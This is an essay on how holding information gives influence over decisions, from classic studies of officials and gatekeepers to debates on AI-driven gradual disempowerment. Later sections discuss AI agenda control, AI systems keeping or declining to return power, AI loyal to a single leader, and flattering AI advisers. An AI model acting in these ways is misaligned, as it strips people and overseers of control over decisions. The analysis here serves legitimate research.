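# How advanced AI changes the influence people gain from holding information, and what they do to keep it

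## How holding information gives influence over decisions

Informational power is influence over a decision that comes from holding or controlling information the decision-maker needs. The decision-maker is the person or body with the right to make the decision, such as a minister, a board, a legislature or a manager. Information holders are people whose influence rests on knowing something the decision-maker does not, such as officials, technical experts, lobbyists, managers and skilled workers. Social scientists have studied this kind of influence for about a century, mostly in government offices and large firms. Advanced AI gives them reason to study it again, because decision-makers can now ask an AI system many questions they used to ask a person. How much influence information holders lose as a result depends on where their influence came from.

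"Information control as a power resource", a 1972 article by the organisational researcher Andrew Pettigrew, describes a computer purchase in the 1960s that he followed from inside an English company. The directors had the right to choose the machine but knew little about computers. The company's specialists in systems and programming knew more, but they worked under a head of management services, and most of what they or the competing manufacturers had to tell the board went through that manager. The manager favoured a different manufacturer from the ones the specialists favoured, and gave the board the case for that supplier along with unfavourable material about its rivals. The specialists' case for the other machines either never reached the directors or reached them only in the manager's version. The board bought the machine the manager wanted, in a contract that eventually came to £3.5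 million.

The programmers knew more about computers than the manager did. The manager's advantage came from being the only person who dealt with all three groups involved: the specialists, the manufacturers and the directors.

### The terms

A person in that position is a gatekeeper, an information holder who controls what reaches the decision-maker from others. The board in Pettigrew's firm kept its formal authority, the right to decide. But a good part of the real authority, effective control over what is decided, had moved down to someone with no right to decide anything about the purchase. People who profit from this gap between formal and real authority collect what economists call an information rent, which is the extra money, budget, freedom or policy concessions they obtain because others cannot see what they know. Some of what people know is tacit knowledge, know-how and judgement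 that they use but have not written down, and may be unable to, such as a mechanic's ability to hear that a machine is badly set. Withholding means deliberately not sharing knowledge, or keeping it out of records from which a colleague, or now an AI system, could learn.

Informational power is easy to confuse with other kinds of power because the same people often hold several. A voter's ballot counts however little the voter knows. A donor can give or refuse money, a workforce can walk out, and an army can use force, all without telling the decision-maker anything new. Substitution, which means using an AI system in place of a person (and not alongside that person) as a source of information or advice, directly weakens informational power but leaves the power of votes, money and force unchanged. Workers' power depends partly on what they know and partly on the work they do. If an AI system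 tells a factory manager why a machine has stopped, the mechanic loses an advantage in knowledge, but someone still has to do the repair, and a mechanic who is hard to replace can still bargain unless the factory has a machine that can do it.

### Official secrets and unwritten repairs

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of officials' power in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. A passage from it, which Hurst (2019) reprints for students in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, lists the features of a modern office. The office runs on written files, its staff need thorough expert training, and it follows general rules of which the officials have special technical knowledge. These features give officials power over the minister who is supposed to be in charge. The minister comes from politics and leaves after a few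 years, while the officials have the files, the training and the memory of what happened last time. Weber compared the politician to an amateur facing experts, and thought an absolute monarch was no better placed. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees against serfdom, and by Weber's account the officials let them lapse because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas.

Training would give officials an advantage even if they hid nothing, but Weber argued that they deliberately increase it by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret where they can. He regarded the "official secret" as bureaucracy's own invention, which officials defend well beyond diplomacy and defence, where secrecy has an obvious use. They also resist a parliament's attempts to get information from its own experts or from interest groups, because a badly informed parliament is weak. Weber made an exception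 for business owners, who usually know their own field better than the officials who regulate them, because firms lose money when they make mistakes and an official who gets a statistic wrong does not.

Weber's readers have never quite agreed on whether officials' power comes mainly from secrecy or from competence. Adler (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, points out that Weber named two separate sources of authority in a bureaucracy, holding a legally defined office and exercising control on the basis of knowledge. The first is formal authority, and the second is the source of informational power. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's remark that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance" and traces it to bureaucracy's unmatched capacity for complex administrative work. On that reading, secrecy adds to officials' power but isn't essential to it, because they would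 have power over ministers even if every file were open, as long as nobody else had the time or training to read the files. Weber argued from history and not from measurement, so his account cannot settle how much secrecy and competence each contribute. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a machine that reads files quickly can make up for a lack of time or training, but it cannot read a file that officials refuse to hand over.

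The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a group whose power depended on there being no files. He studied the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly from 1956. His resulting book, *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964; Portuguese edition, *O Fenômeno Burocrático*), is the standard study of informational power among people near the bottom of an organisation. Rules covered nearly everything in these factories. Seniority decided who worked which machine, norms fixed the output, and supervisors had almost no discretion. Machine breakdowns were the one important event that no rule could schedule, and they happened often because the raw tobacco varied so much.

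*Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on the study, describes how the workshops were organized. Each had between 60 and 120 production workers, most of them women, and about a dozen maintenance workers, each of whom had sole charge of three machines. If a machine stopped for less than an hour and a half, its crew had to work harder to make up the lost output. If it stopped for longer, they went to an annex to do unpleasant, worse-paid jobs or moved to other machines by order of seniority. So a crew's working day depended on how quickly its machine was repaired, and only the maintenance worker could influence that.

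The maintenance workers guarded this advantage carefully. They explained nothing about a repair to anyone outside the group, and the one unforgivable offence for a machine operator was trying to adjust the machine herself. Plans and maintenance instructions had disappeared from the shop floor. Head office had manuals, but Crozier's researchers could not find written instructions for setting or repairing the machines in any of the three factories they studied closely. New maintenance workers learned the settings and other techniques slowly from older colleagues. They accepted years of tedious apprenticeship because the whole group's position depended on this arrangement.

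The maintenance workers therefore had more power in the workshop than the supervisors. Supervisors ranked above the machine crews but had no say over breakdowns, the problem those crews cared about most, and Crozier found them demoralised and resigned. Only a third of production workers said that the maintenance workers did what they could to repair a machine quickly, yet few would criticise their own mechanic. Crozier concluded that being predictable in such an organisation is a sure sign of being inferior, because the people with power are those whose behaviour is not fixed by the rules when everyone else's is.

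Some of the maintenance workers' power plainly came from labour and organisation, not from information. They held the posts in the trade unions, and a strike was sure to succeed with their support and would probably fail without it. Crozier also thought their position was precarious, because nobody regarded it as legitimate and they could demand only what the production workers would tolerate. But the missing instructions are hard to explain except as withholding. Skilled repairs surely relied partly on tacit knowledge, though the manuals at head office show that much of what the maintenance workers guarded could be written down. The monopoly's technical engineers, who supervised the maintenance workers, had the same interest. They preferred to keep their own job ill-defined and resisted attempts to rationalise it, even though this meant more work for them.

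Crozier had already seen the general pattern in a study of the Paris postal cheque centre that began in 1954. According to Musselin's summary in *Michel Crozier* (2024), decision-makers lack the information they need, and the people who have it gain nothing by passing it on.

### Bureaus that alone know their costs

Weber and Crozier described who gets their way, and the American economist William Niskanen tried to work out how much it costs everyone else. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he modelled a government bureau that supplies a service to its sponsor, a legislature. The head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget because salary, reputation, patronage and the power to change things all grow with it. The bureau offers a total output for a total budget, which the sponsor can take or leave, rather than selling its service by the unit.

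In Niskanen's worked example, the first unit of the service is worth 200 to the public and each further unit is worth one less. The cost per unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with each unit of output. Competing firms would expand until the value of one more unit equalled its price, and that happens at 100 units:

200 − Q = 75 + 0.25Q, so Q = 100.

The public would pay 100 for each, or 10,000 in all, for a service worth 15,000 to it, and would be 5,000 better off. The bureau does its sums differently. The most the legislature would pay for Q units is their total value, 200Q − 0.5Q². The least it costs to produce them is 75Q + 0.25Q². A head of bureau who wants the largest budget keeps adding output until the two are equal:

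200Q − 0.5Q² = 75Q + 0.25Q², so Q = 166.7.

The budget is now 19,444, nearly double, and the public's gain has fallen from 5,000 to zero. The bureau produces too much, since the last unit is worth about 33 and costs about 158. The surplus of those who supply its staff and materials rises from 1,250 to 3,472, and Niskanen expected them to be the bureau's keenest defenders. An efficiency expert would find no waste, because the whole budget goes into production at the lowest possible cost.

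A legislature that knew these cost figures could refuse the package and demand 100 units for 10,000. In the fuller version of the theory, which Niskanen published in 1971 as *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, it can't do this because only the bureau knows its true costs. If those costs are low enough, the bureau also receives more money than it needs to produce the service. Suppose the unit cost in the example starts at 25 instead of 75. Output rises to 200 units, where one more would be worth nothing, and the legislature will pay 20,000 for a service that costs only 15,000 to produce. The remaining 5,000 is slack that the bureau's managers can spend on spare staff or comfort. Niskanen remarked that an outside analyst looking for this slack should expect no help from the bureau, which has no reason to reveal its lowest possible cost or even to find out what it is.

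Niskanen's theory was influential, but Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that its legislature behaves very strangely. It tells the bureau the most it would pay for every level of service and then lets the bureau pick the level. Real legislatures make the final decision on budgets themselves. They can audit a bureau, compare it with another bureau or a private contractor, or cut its budget and see what happens. They can also keep quiet about how much they would be willing to pay, which the bureau needs to know as much as the legislature needs to know the bureau's costs. In Miller and Moe's own model, the bureau and legislature bargain, and the size of government depends mainly on how the legislature chooses to oversee the bureau. Niskanen replied, in effect, that the committees in charge of a bureau usually want more of its service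 than the whole legislature does, so they side with the bureau. Miller and Moe answered that studies of budgeting tended to find appropriations committees rather frugal.

A second objection is that officials care about the surplus, the difference between their budget and the lowest cost of what they have promised to deliver, rather than the size of the budget itself. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman compares the head of a ten-million-dollar bureau who must spend all but 100,000 dollars of it on paper for tax forms with the head of a one-million-dollar bureau who has no duties. Most people would rather be the second. According to Brown's reading notes, *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, Niskanen came round to much the same position and restated officials' aim as the discretionary budget.

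The change of motive weakens the theory more than it may seem to. If the bureau in Niskanen's first example seeks the largest surplus and keeps all its other advantages, it does best by producing about 83 units, fewer than competing firms would supply.

| | Competing firms | Bureau seeking the largest budget | Bureau seeking the largest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 166.7 | 83.3 |
| Budget or total price | 10,000 | 19,444 | 13,194 |
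| Lowest possible cost | 10,000 | 19,444 | 7,986 |
| Public's net gain | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack kept by the bureau | 0 | 0 | 5,208 |

The first two columns are Niskanen's figures, and the third follows from the same value and cost curves. The conclusion that bureaus produce too much therefore depends on a doubtful guess about motives. But whatever the motive, someone who alone knows the cost of a service can usually get better terms than someone whose costs are public. The gain may come as budget, output or an easy life, and it cannot much exceed what the sponsor would have to spend to find out the true cost. Niskanen saw that finding out could be expensive. An analyst cannot learn a bureau's lowest cost from its past budgets and has to build the figure up from detailed estimates of how the work is done and what each input costs. Niskanen said this creates "an extraordinary demand for analysis",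 which in 1968 meant many expensive analysts.

### Influence that legislators hand over

In the cases so far, decision-makers would gladly have removed the informational power others held over them, but legislatures sometimes create such power deliberately. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel gave the best-known explanation in a 1987 article on standing committees in the United States Congress. Legislators know what results they want, but not which bill will produce them. A committee can find out, but this takes time and staff. If the whole chamber can then amend the committee's bill freely, the other members will infer from the bill what the committee has learned and rewrite it to suit themselves. A committee that expects this has less reason to do the work, and some reason to be vague about what it found.

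The chamber can instead tie its own hands with a rule that it will accept or reject the bill as it stands. The committee can now tilt the bill somewhat towards its own preferences, and the tilt is what pays for the study. This is an information rent in the form of a policy concession. The other members grant it with open eyes, because they lose less from a slightly tilted bill than from an ignorant one. The bargain holds only if the committee's wishes are not too far from the chamber's; with a committee of extremists, the members do better to keep their right to amend. (Later work on the mathematics of authority and advice makes much of this distance between adviser and decision-maker.)

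Some political scientists argue that committees get their power from agreements about votes rather than from what they know. In this view, legislators trade favours so that each group controls the subject its voters care about most. Members from farm states, for example, run farm policy and leave the ports to someone else. The expertise and vote-trading accounts fit many of the same rules of procedure, and a committee can be both an expert body and a party to a deal. But if cheap analysis became available to every member, committees would lose the reason for any privileges based on expertise and very little of the power they hold through traded votes.

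Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their aim is to change minds. "Lobbying as legislative subsidy" (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation. Legislators care about far more issues than their small staffs can work on. In this account, a lobbyist supplies facts, policy analysis, a forecast of how colleagues will vote, and perhaps a draft amendment, all on one issue. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinion, but it makes work on that issue easier, so the legislator does more of it and puts off other causes that he or she sincerely supports.

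Very little of this information needs to be secret. A legislator's staff could often look up the same facts and draft the same amendment if they had two free weeks. The lobbyist has influence because the staff don't have that time, and this influence affects which subjects get attention more than how anyone votes. Hall and Deardorff proposed a theory and used it to reinterpret existing evidence. Their account does not rule out that lobbyists also persuade legislators, or that campaign money helps lobbyists get access. It does explain why helping a legislator who already agrees with you can be worth paying for. AI systems now provide the same kind of help, research and drafting on request, to anyone.

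### When information gives influence

People gain informational power only if the information they hold matters to the decision, others can't easily get it, and the decision-maker believes the person who supplies it.

Expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the first condition, as Crozier found in a provincial administration. Its technical experts made decisions that took considerable skill, but improved methods had made those decisions routine, and the experts had lost their bargaining power. An official who worked beside them had bargaining power despite doing quite elementary work. The official dealt with members of the public, whose reactions nobody could predict and who could damage the office's reputation. *Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980) generalises from such observations that the people who gain power are those who control most of the crucial uncertainties.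 It adds that organisations create some of these uncertainties themselves, through the way they distribute authority and lay out their channels of information. Pettigrew's gatekeeper relied on an uncertainty of this kind. If the programmers had been allowed to brief the directors, computers would have been just as complex, but the manager would have had much less influence over the choice.

Cost, in the second condition, includes anything that makes information hard to get or use, not only money. The tobacco monopoly's management owned the repair manuals but couldn't benefit from them, because the manuals were in Paris and no supervisor on the shop floor knew enough to use them. Weber's minister may have the right to see a file but no time to understand it. Secrecy, distance, lack of training and lack of time are all obstacles, and each has a different remedy. Computers and monitoring devices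 have already reduced some of these obstacles in some trades. AI further reduces those that come from lack of time and training. It helps less where the knowledge exists only in someone's head or is kept secret.

To gain influence from information, its holder must also be believed. People notice this condition last, perhaps because it has so little to do with what anyone knows. If a legislature assumes every bureau inflates its costs and cuts every request by a fifth, even a truthful bureau gains little from being the only one that knows its true costs. Lobbyists and committees do best with people who share their aims, partly because such people have less reason to suspect them. Pettigrew thought the manager's standing with the directors mattered a great deal in the computer purchase, alongside the manager's control over the information reaching them. The directors could not judge whether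 what they heard about the rival machines was fair, but they had worked with the manager before and signed the contract.

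## The view that AI will make most people unnecessary to those who decide

Governments and companies have reasons beyond goodwill to look after people, because they need them to work, pay taxes, fight and explain what is going on. The most pessimistic view of how AI will affect informational power is that it will remove most of that need. Officials, experts and workers would then lose influence, even though many might keep their titles and all might still vote.

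Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the standard case for this view in *Position*, a conference paper they first released in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*. They wanted an alternative to the better-known scenarios in which an AI system suddenly takes over. In their account, people influence large institutions partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. For example, a government loses revenue if it ruins its workers, and a ministry that ignores its engineers gets bad bridges.

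The next premise is that AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more of this work, including the thinking. An institution that keeps people in jobs an AI could do then pays more and moves more slowly than its rivals, so a company loses customers and a state falls behind other countries. Even leaders who would rather keep their staff therefore have a reason to replace them. Each replacement makes sense to the person who orders it, but it slightly reduces the institution's need for people and its reason to serve them. Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere more likely. For example, people with less money have less say in politics, and political decisions affect how much money they get. All of this can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system intending it.

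This argument is about incentives, and it depends on AI that can do far more than advise. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who holds a version of the view, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. She expects the change to come when AI can do most or all human work.

### Advice, labour and taxes

The argument combines a claim about people's labour with a claim about their knowledge, and the two could come true at different times. Hadshar mostly makes the claim about labour. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon currently needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Their labour is also an asset that nobody can confiscate. If a small group could get the same work from AI systems, most people would have nothing left to bargain with. A state that taxed AI companies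 instead of wages would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or healthy.

The claim about knowledge requires much less from AI. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply by another Forethought researcher, quotes the paper's prediction that politicians will turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". To give this advice, an AI system needs only to read, draft and answer questions, and some decision-makers already use AI this way. A ministry's economists could therefore lose their influence over the minister while still employed and paying income tax.

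But that alone would not disempower most people, because the minister would still need taxpayers, soldiers and votes. Information holders would lose influence, but they are a small part of the population, and other people might even be glad of their loss. To conclude that most people would become unnecessary, Kulveit and colleagues also need the claim about labour. The claims support each other, because people who no longer do a job soon lose the knowledge that others would consult them for.

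### Counting who can decide

People may not notice a slow loss of influence while it is happening. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure it using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can secure any option its members agree on, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

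AI can change these figures in three ways. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in the decision. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and join decisive coalitions. Under AI agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who choose.

Suppose, for example, that five officials choose the site of a new hospital by majority vote. Any three who agree can get the site they want, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. Then two officials retire. If the ministry abolishes their seats because an AI system now does their work, any two of the three remaining officials can decide. If the ministry gives the seats to two AI systems instead, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human, so the officials can decide without an AI vote only if all three agree. If a third seat went to an AI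 system, the three AI systems could outvote the two remaining officials, who could no longer decide anything without an AI vote.

Now suppose all five officials keep their seats, but an AI system draws up a shortlist of at least two sites. The officials cannot choose a site that is missing from the list, even if all five want it. Three officials can secure the site they want only if the system lists it, so the system belongs to every minimal coalition even though it has no vote.

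| Who takes part | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions that are all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 16 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three officials, two seats abolished | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three officials and two AI systems | 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five officials, with an AI system choosing the shortlist | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Counting only votes would make the last committee look the same as the first. This is a practical problem for the metrics, because agenda control is the pathway closest to informational power. The manager in Pettigrew's study of a computer purchase had no vote on the board either. To count the coalitions correctly, an observer has to find out how options got onto the list and what was left off, which the committee members don't know. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum level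 of human participation in important decisions, but a rule that only reserved seats for humans would not change how the shortlist is made.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways. He suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. These are easier to observe than coalitions, but a low override rate may mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the recommendations are good.

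In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The AI system in the example would be that coalition by itself if it could list just one site and the committee had to accept it. Boudreaux doubts that people could easily reverse this. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every organisation that relied on them would be slow and expensive.

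However, the number of coalitions does not show who is in charge. Five officials who must decide unanimously also form a single minimal coalition, and so does a human dictator. These cases differ in who belongs to the coalition. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think the dictator is the more likely danger.

### Officials who refuse and officials who delay

Officials also influence decisions after a minister has made them, because they have to judge how a general rule applies to particular people. This room for judgement is called discretion. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask what happens when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of decision, takes over this judgement. They start from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state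 and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. Automating discretion is one way AGI could upset that balance. A government that can watch everyone and apply its rules without relying on officials' judgement may become a "despotic Leviathan".

Bullock and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, an "absent Leviathan". If private groups have AGI too, the state may lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern them. This complicates the pessimistic view, because ministers who no longer need officials may themselves become unnecessary to other people.

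They also give a reason to expect the change to be slower than the technology. In one field evaluation they cite, a government used an AI system to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the flagged firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. Better information did not by itself give the department's leaders more control over its actions.

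Human officials can also refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats this as one of the remaining checks on governments, especially in the army, the police and the intelligence services, where secrecy weakens outside oversight. It gives the example of South Korea in December 2024, when the president declared martial law and several military commanders refused orders. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. AI systems that obeyed, or were personally loyal to the president, would not have provided this check. Hadshar adds that a leader could automate the jobs of the officials most likely to object, and that an AI system in such a job may have no way to alert anyone outside.

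The commanders had power because the president needed their soldiers, regardless of what the president knew. The power to delay an order, by contrast, depends on what a minister doesn't know. Officials who dislike an order can say that it raises legal difficulties or will take eight months, and a minister who knows little about the work cannot tell whether this is true. The officials under Frederick the Great who let his decrees against serfdom lapse had some of this power. Advice from an AI system could weaken it long before any machine could replace a soldier or a tax inspector, since the minister only has to learn that the job should take three weeks. Informational power is therefore only part of the check that Forethought describes, but it is probably the part that will disappear first.

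Frederick's officials also show that delay protects bad arrangements as well as good ones. Forethought proposes remedies meant to keep the legal check without relying on officials' reluctance. Governments would use AI systems trained to follow the law as well as instructions, and would keep full logs of what the systems did. These logs could make automated offices easier to audit than offices staffed by people. The remedies work only if someone independent of the leader can read the logs and has a say in how the systems are trained.

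### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

Davidson agrees that once citizens' labour has no economic value, states have less reason to look after them, and that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But he disagrees that these people would then lose power too. If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it works for want, the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose power only by giving it up, and he sees little reason for them to do so. There may be only a few dozen of them, they could use AI to help them make agreements, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The result would be an extreme concentration of power among humans. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned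 AI. The figure comes from rough notes after a couple of days' thought, so it shows little more than which outcome worries him more.

One of the paper's authors replied that Davidson puts too much trust in formal authority. Much of what the British state does, including collecting taxes, is done in the King's name, but he has very little say in it. The person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than commands it. On this view, the outcome depends on whom a government's AI systems obey. If they serve the state as an institution, its human leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country is heading towards dictatorship, which its citizens and the rest of the state would fight.

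Another participant in the discussion objected to the royal example because English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and later monarchs had seen Louis XVI executed by the time they gave up their remaining powers. If that is the right comparison, leaders would notice the threat to their power and resist it. The example still shows that formal and real authority can stay separated for centuries, but not that they can become separated without a struggle.

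Another co-author offered a different mechanism, which does not depend on leaders being deceived. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain that brings a lifetime of wealth and power but leaves the AI systems in control afterwards. Leaders who refused would fall behind those who accepted. Davidson answers that a leader could hand control to an AI system that represents the leader's interests and lose nothing important. Neither side can yet say whether that is possible, because it depends on how well alignment works and how much it costs.

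The outcome of this argument makes little difference to most information holders, because Davidson and the paper both describe futures in which officials, experts and skilled workers have lost their influence over decisions. The disagreement is about whether a few dozen leaders would still be making those decisions.

### Asking an AI how to keep influence

Davidson's case relies heavily on advice from AI. Leaders about to lose power could ask a truthful AI system whether this is happening and what to do about it, and it is hard to imagine that they would never ask. Ordinary people could ask the same questions.

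Davidson's critics doubt that good advice would be enough, since political leaders can already get it and regularly choose bad advisers. Davidson concedes that warnings may work better against obvious disasters than against a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. He also says truthful advice might become scarce, because people like to be flattered, companies may not want to sell a system that criticises their actions, and governments may prefer one that justifies their policies. But he notes that AI systems have to be accurate wherever users can check them, that this accuracy may carry over to other questions, and that companies could keep truthful systems for their own use. Nobody has tested which of these pressures would be stronger over decades.

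Even perfect advice is more useful to some people than to others, because learning that they are losing influence helps only those who still have some. A head of government who learns that a new system will take over the cabinet's decisions can cancel it, while a junior official can complain, join a union or look for another job.

A more ambitious proposal is to give everyone an AI representative that would bargain, object and lobby for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar, but Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would not restore the balance, because states and companies would have better representatives.

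He compares it to suing a large company. The company can already hire better lawyers, but it relies on human brains, as its opponent does, and on some questions it can do no better than its cleverest employee, so one person can sometimes outwit it. If AI does the thinking, the company can buy more of it, and can run the most expensive model for as long as it likes against a citizen with a cheap one. The company's AI systems can also share information and follow one plan, while the citizens' representatives each serve someone with different aims and must agree before they can act together.

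Kulveit's argument is strongest where more thinking keeps producing better results, as it might in a long negotiation or a complicated lawsuit, and weaker where a modest amount is enough. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay argued that if a small share of the world's AI is enough to produce writing about as engaging as people can take in, having a hundred times more adds little persuasive power. A citizen who wants to know whether a benefit decision broke the rules may likewise need only a competent system and access to the file. Kulveit acknowledges that there is no good theory of how differences in AI ability affect bargains. His research group tried to study the question by having AI systems negotiate with each other, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

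He still thinks people would be a little better off with personal representatives. But to keep their influence from shrinking, he thinks they would need something like a state whose own purpose was to empower its citizens.

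## The view that decisions improve when gatekeepers lose their hold

A contractor who pads an estimate or an official who leaves bad news out of a report harms other people. Some writers therefore expect decisions to improve as AI makes estimates and reports easier to check. They agree with the pessimists that many information holders will lose influence, but they think this influence has done too much harm to taxpayers, shareholders and the public.

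Tshilidzi Marwala makes this case about companies in *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?*, published by the United Nations University in June 2026. Adam Smith observed that managers take less care of other people's money than the owners would. Boards and regulators know less about a company than its managers do, so they use audits, contracts and bonuses to protect themselves. Live data and AI systems that analyse it now let a board see much of what a manager sees. Marwala expects managers to have less freedom to choose what they disclose, and information rents, the gains from knowing what others don't, to shrink.

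### Cheaper checks and smaller rents

Agency costs are the losses that arise when one person has another act for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definition, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling proposed in 1976. It adds together what the first person spends on monitoring, what the second spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the value lost because the second person's decisions still differ from what the first would have wanted. When monitoring gets cheaper, people can do more of it and lose less to bad decisions.

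Suppose a city pays a contractor 10 million a year to maintain roads, and the contractor could do the work for 8 million. Engineers and accountants would charge 3 million to work this out, which is more than the 2 million the city would save, so the contractor can keep overcharging. If an AI system can do the same study for 100,000, the city gains 1.9 million in the first year. A contractor who expects such a study has reason to keep the overcharge below 100,000, so that a study would cost more than it saved. In Niskanen's theory, only the bureaus know their true costs, and they would lose most of their slack in the same way. But the study works only if the contractor hands over honest invoices and timesheets.

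*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) applies the argument to the United States government. Agencies need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to tell whether the experts have done well. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during a Supreme Court case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have mostly checked whether agencies followed the right procedure, and the procedures have grown. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

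Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but agencies give most attention to experienced organisations whose objections could lead to lawsuits. Caputo wants AI systems to explain proposals to the people affected and help them write objections that the agency has to answer. Someone whose disability claim fails often gets only a form letter today, but an AI system could tell them which evidence was missing. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and how the result changes under different ones. Caputo thinks existing AI systems could do most of this, though he describes a design and reports no trial of it. He also accepts that AI cannot make legislators supervise an agency if they would rather blame it.

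Easy access to AI analysis should also weaken the influence that firms gain when a regulator relies on them to explain their own industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that research on regulatory capture already treats information from biased advisers as a way for industry to influence regulators. It also says that the knowledge a regulator needs is usually spread across the industry and may not be written down. So a small charity can now get a decent critique of an industry's published safety study, but not the test results that the industry never published.

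### Honest advisers and Covid-19

The researcher Carl Shulman makes a more ambitious argument in Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagines AI advisers that forecast the results of policies better than any person and whose honesty leaders can verify. His main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, which he thinks such advisers could have prevented or made much less harmful.

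In Wuhan, local officials may have kept early news of the outbreak from their superiors to protect their careers. Shulman suggests that national leaders could have used AI to work out what was happening from newspapers and incomplete reports, and to forecast how it might harm them. The local officials would also have had an honest AI adviser. If its advice was to raise the alarm, they could have followed it and cited it when others looked for someone to blame.

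In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a faulty test, and Shulman says the agency kept others from testing in the meantime. An AI adviser could have shown the president how many deaths the delay would cause and how many votes he would lose, and recommended overruling the agency. Governments were also slow to pay for vaccines that might not work, because officials feared embarrassment. Shulman thinks the American programme to mass-produce vaccines early should have spent at least ten times as much. If everyone could see that a trusted AI adviser recommended the spending, officials would have been more embarrassed to ignore the advice than to fund a vaccine that failed.

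The point about blame is the most original part of this view. People often withhold information because telling the truth is dangerous, and an adviser everyone trusts could make it safer. The example is less convincing for Wuhan, because officials who kept news from Beijing could also have kept it out of any system Beijing was using. Shulman's proposed global network of sensors to detect new diseases would partly solve this by bypassing the officials.

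Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that people might not believe the advice, and that politics is about power as much as knowledge. Shulman replied that some people already forecast much better than others, but politicians can't easily tell who they are. He added that not everyone would have to be convinced. Leaders want policies that work or win votes, and they could have people they trust build or audit their AI advisers.

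### Gulf governments and their consultants

Governments also get expertise from consultancies, and critics say they have become too dependent on these firms. Sami Mahroum argues in *El impulso de los países del Golfo hacia una gobernanza* (El Economista, July 2026) that AI lets governments take this work back, and that the first signs are in the Gulf. Governments there have long hired consultants for development plans, investment strategies and giant building projects, in a market expected to exceed $8 billion in 2025. They are now putting far more into AI, including $100 billion for a Saudi project. Mahroum expects the governments' own experts to use systems trained on national data to study more policy options at a fraction of the cost.

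He confines the claim to policy analysis and warns that AI systems can entrench outdated assumptions as easily as they produce new ideas. He also has a business interest in the claim because, according to The National, he founded and runs Spark X, a Dubai company that develops AI tools for policy work.

There is little sign so far that AI is replacing the consultants. In February, Semafor's *Consulting still growing in Saudi despite slowdown* (2026) reported a forecast that consulting revenue in Saudi Arabia would grow by 13% this year, though clients were insisting on fee caps and payment by results. In May the kingdom stopped giving new contracts to Western consultancies. The National's *Saudi Arabia freezes payments to consultancies as Iran war drags on* (2026) attributes this to the war's threat to oil revenue and the government's wish to control spending. The Financial Times also saw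 tension over the consultancies' outsized role, according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *Riyad suspend les nouveaux contrats de conseil*. Saudi leaders may well want to depend on consultants less, but that doesn't show that AI can replace them.

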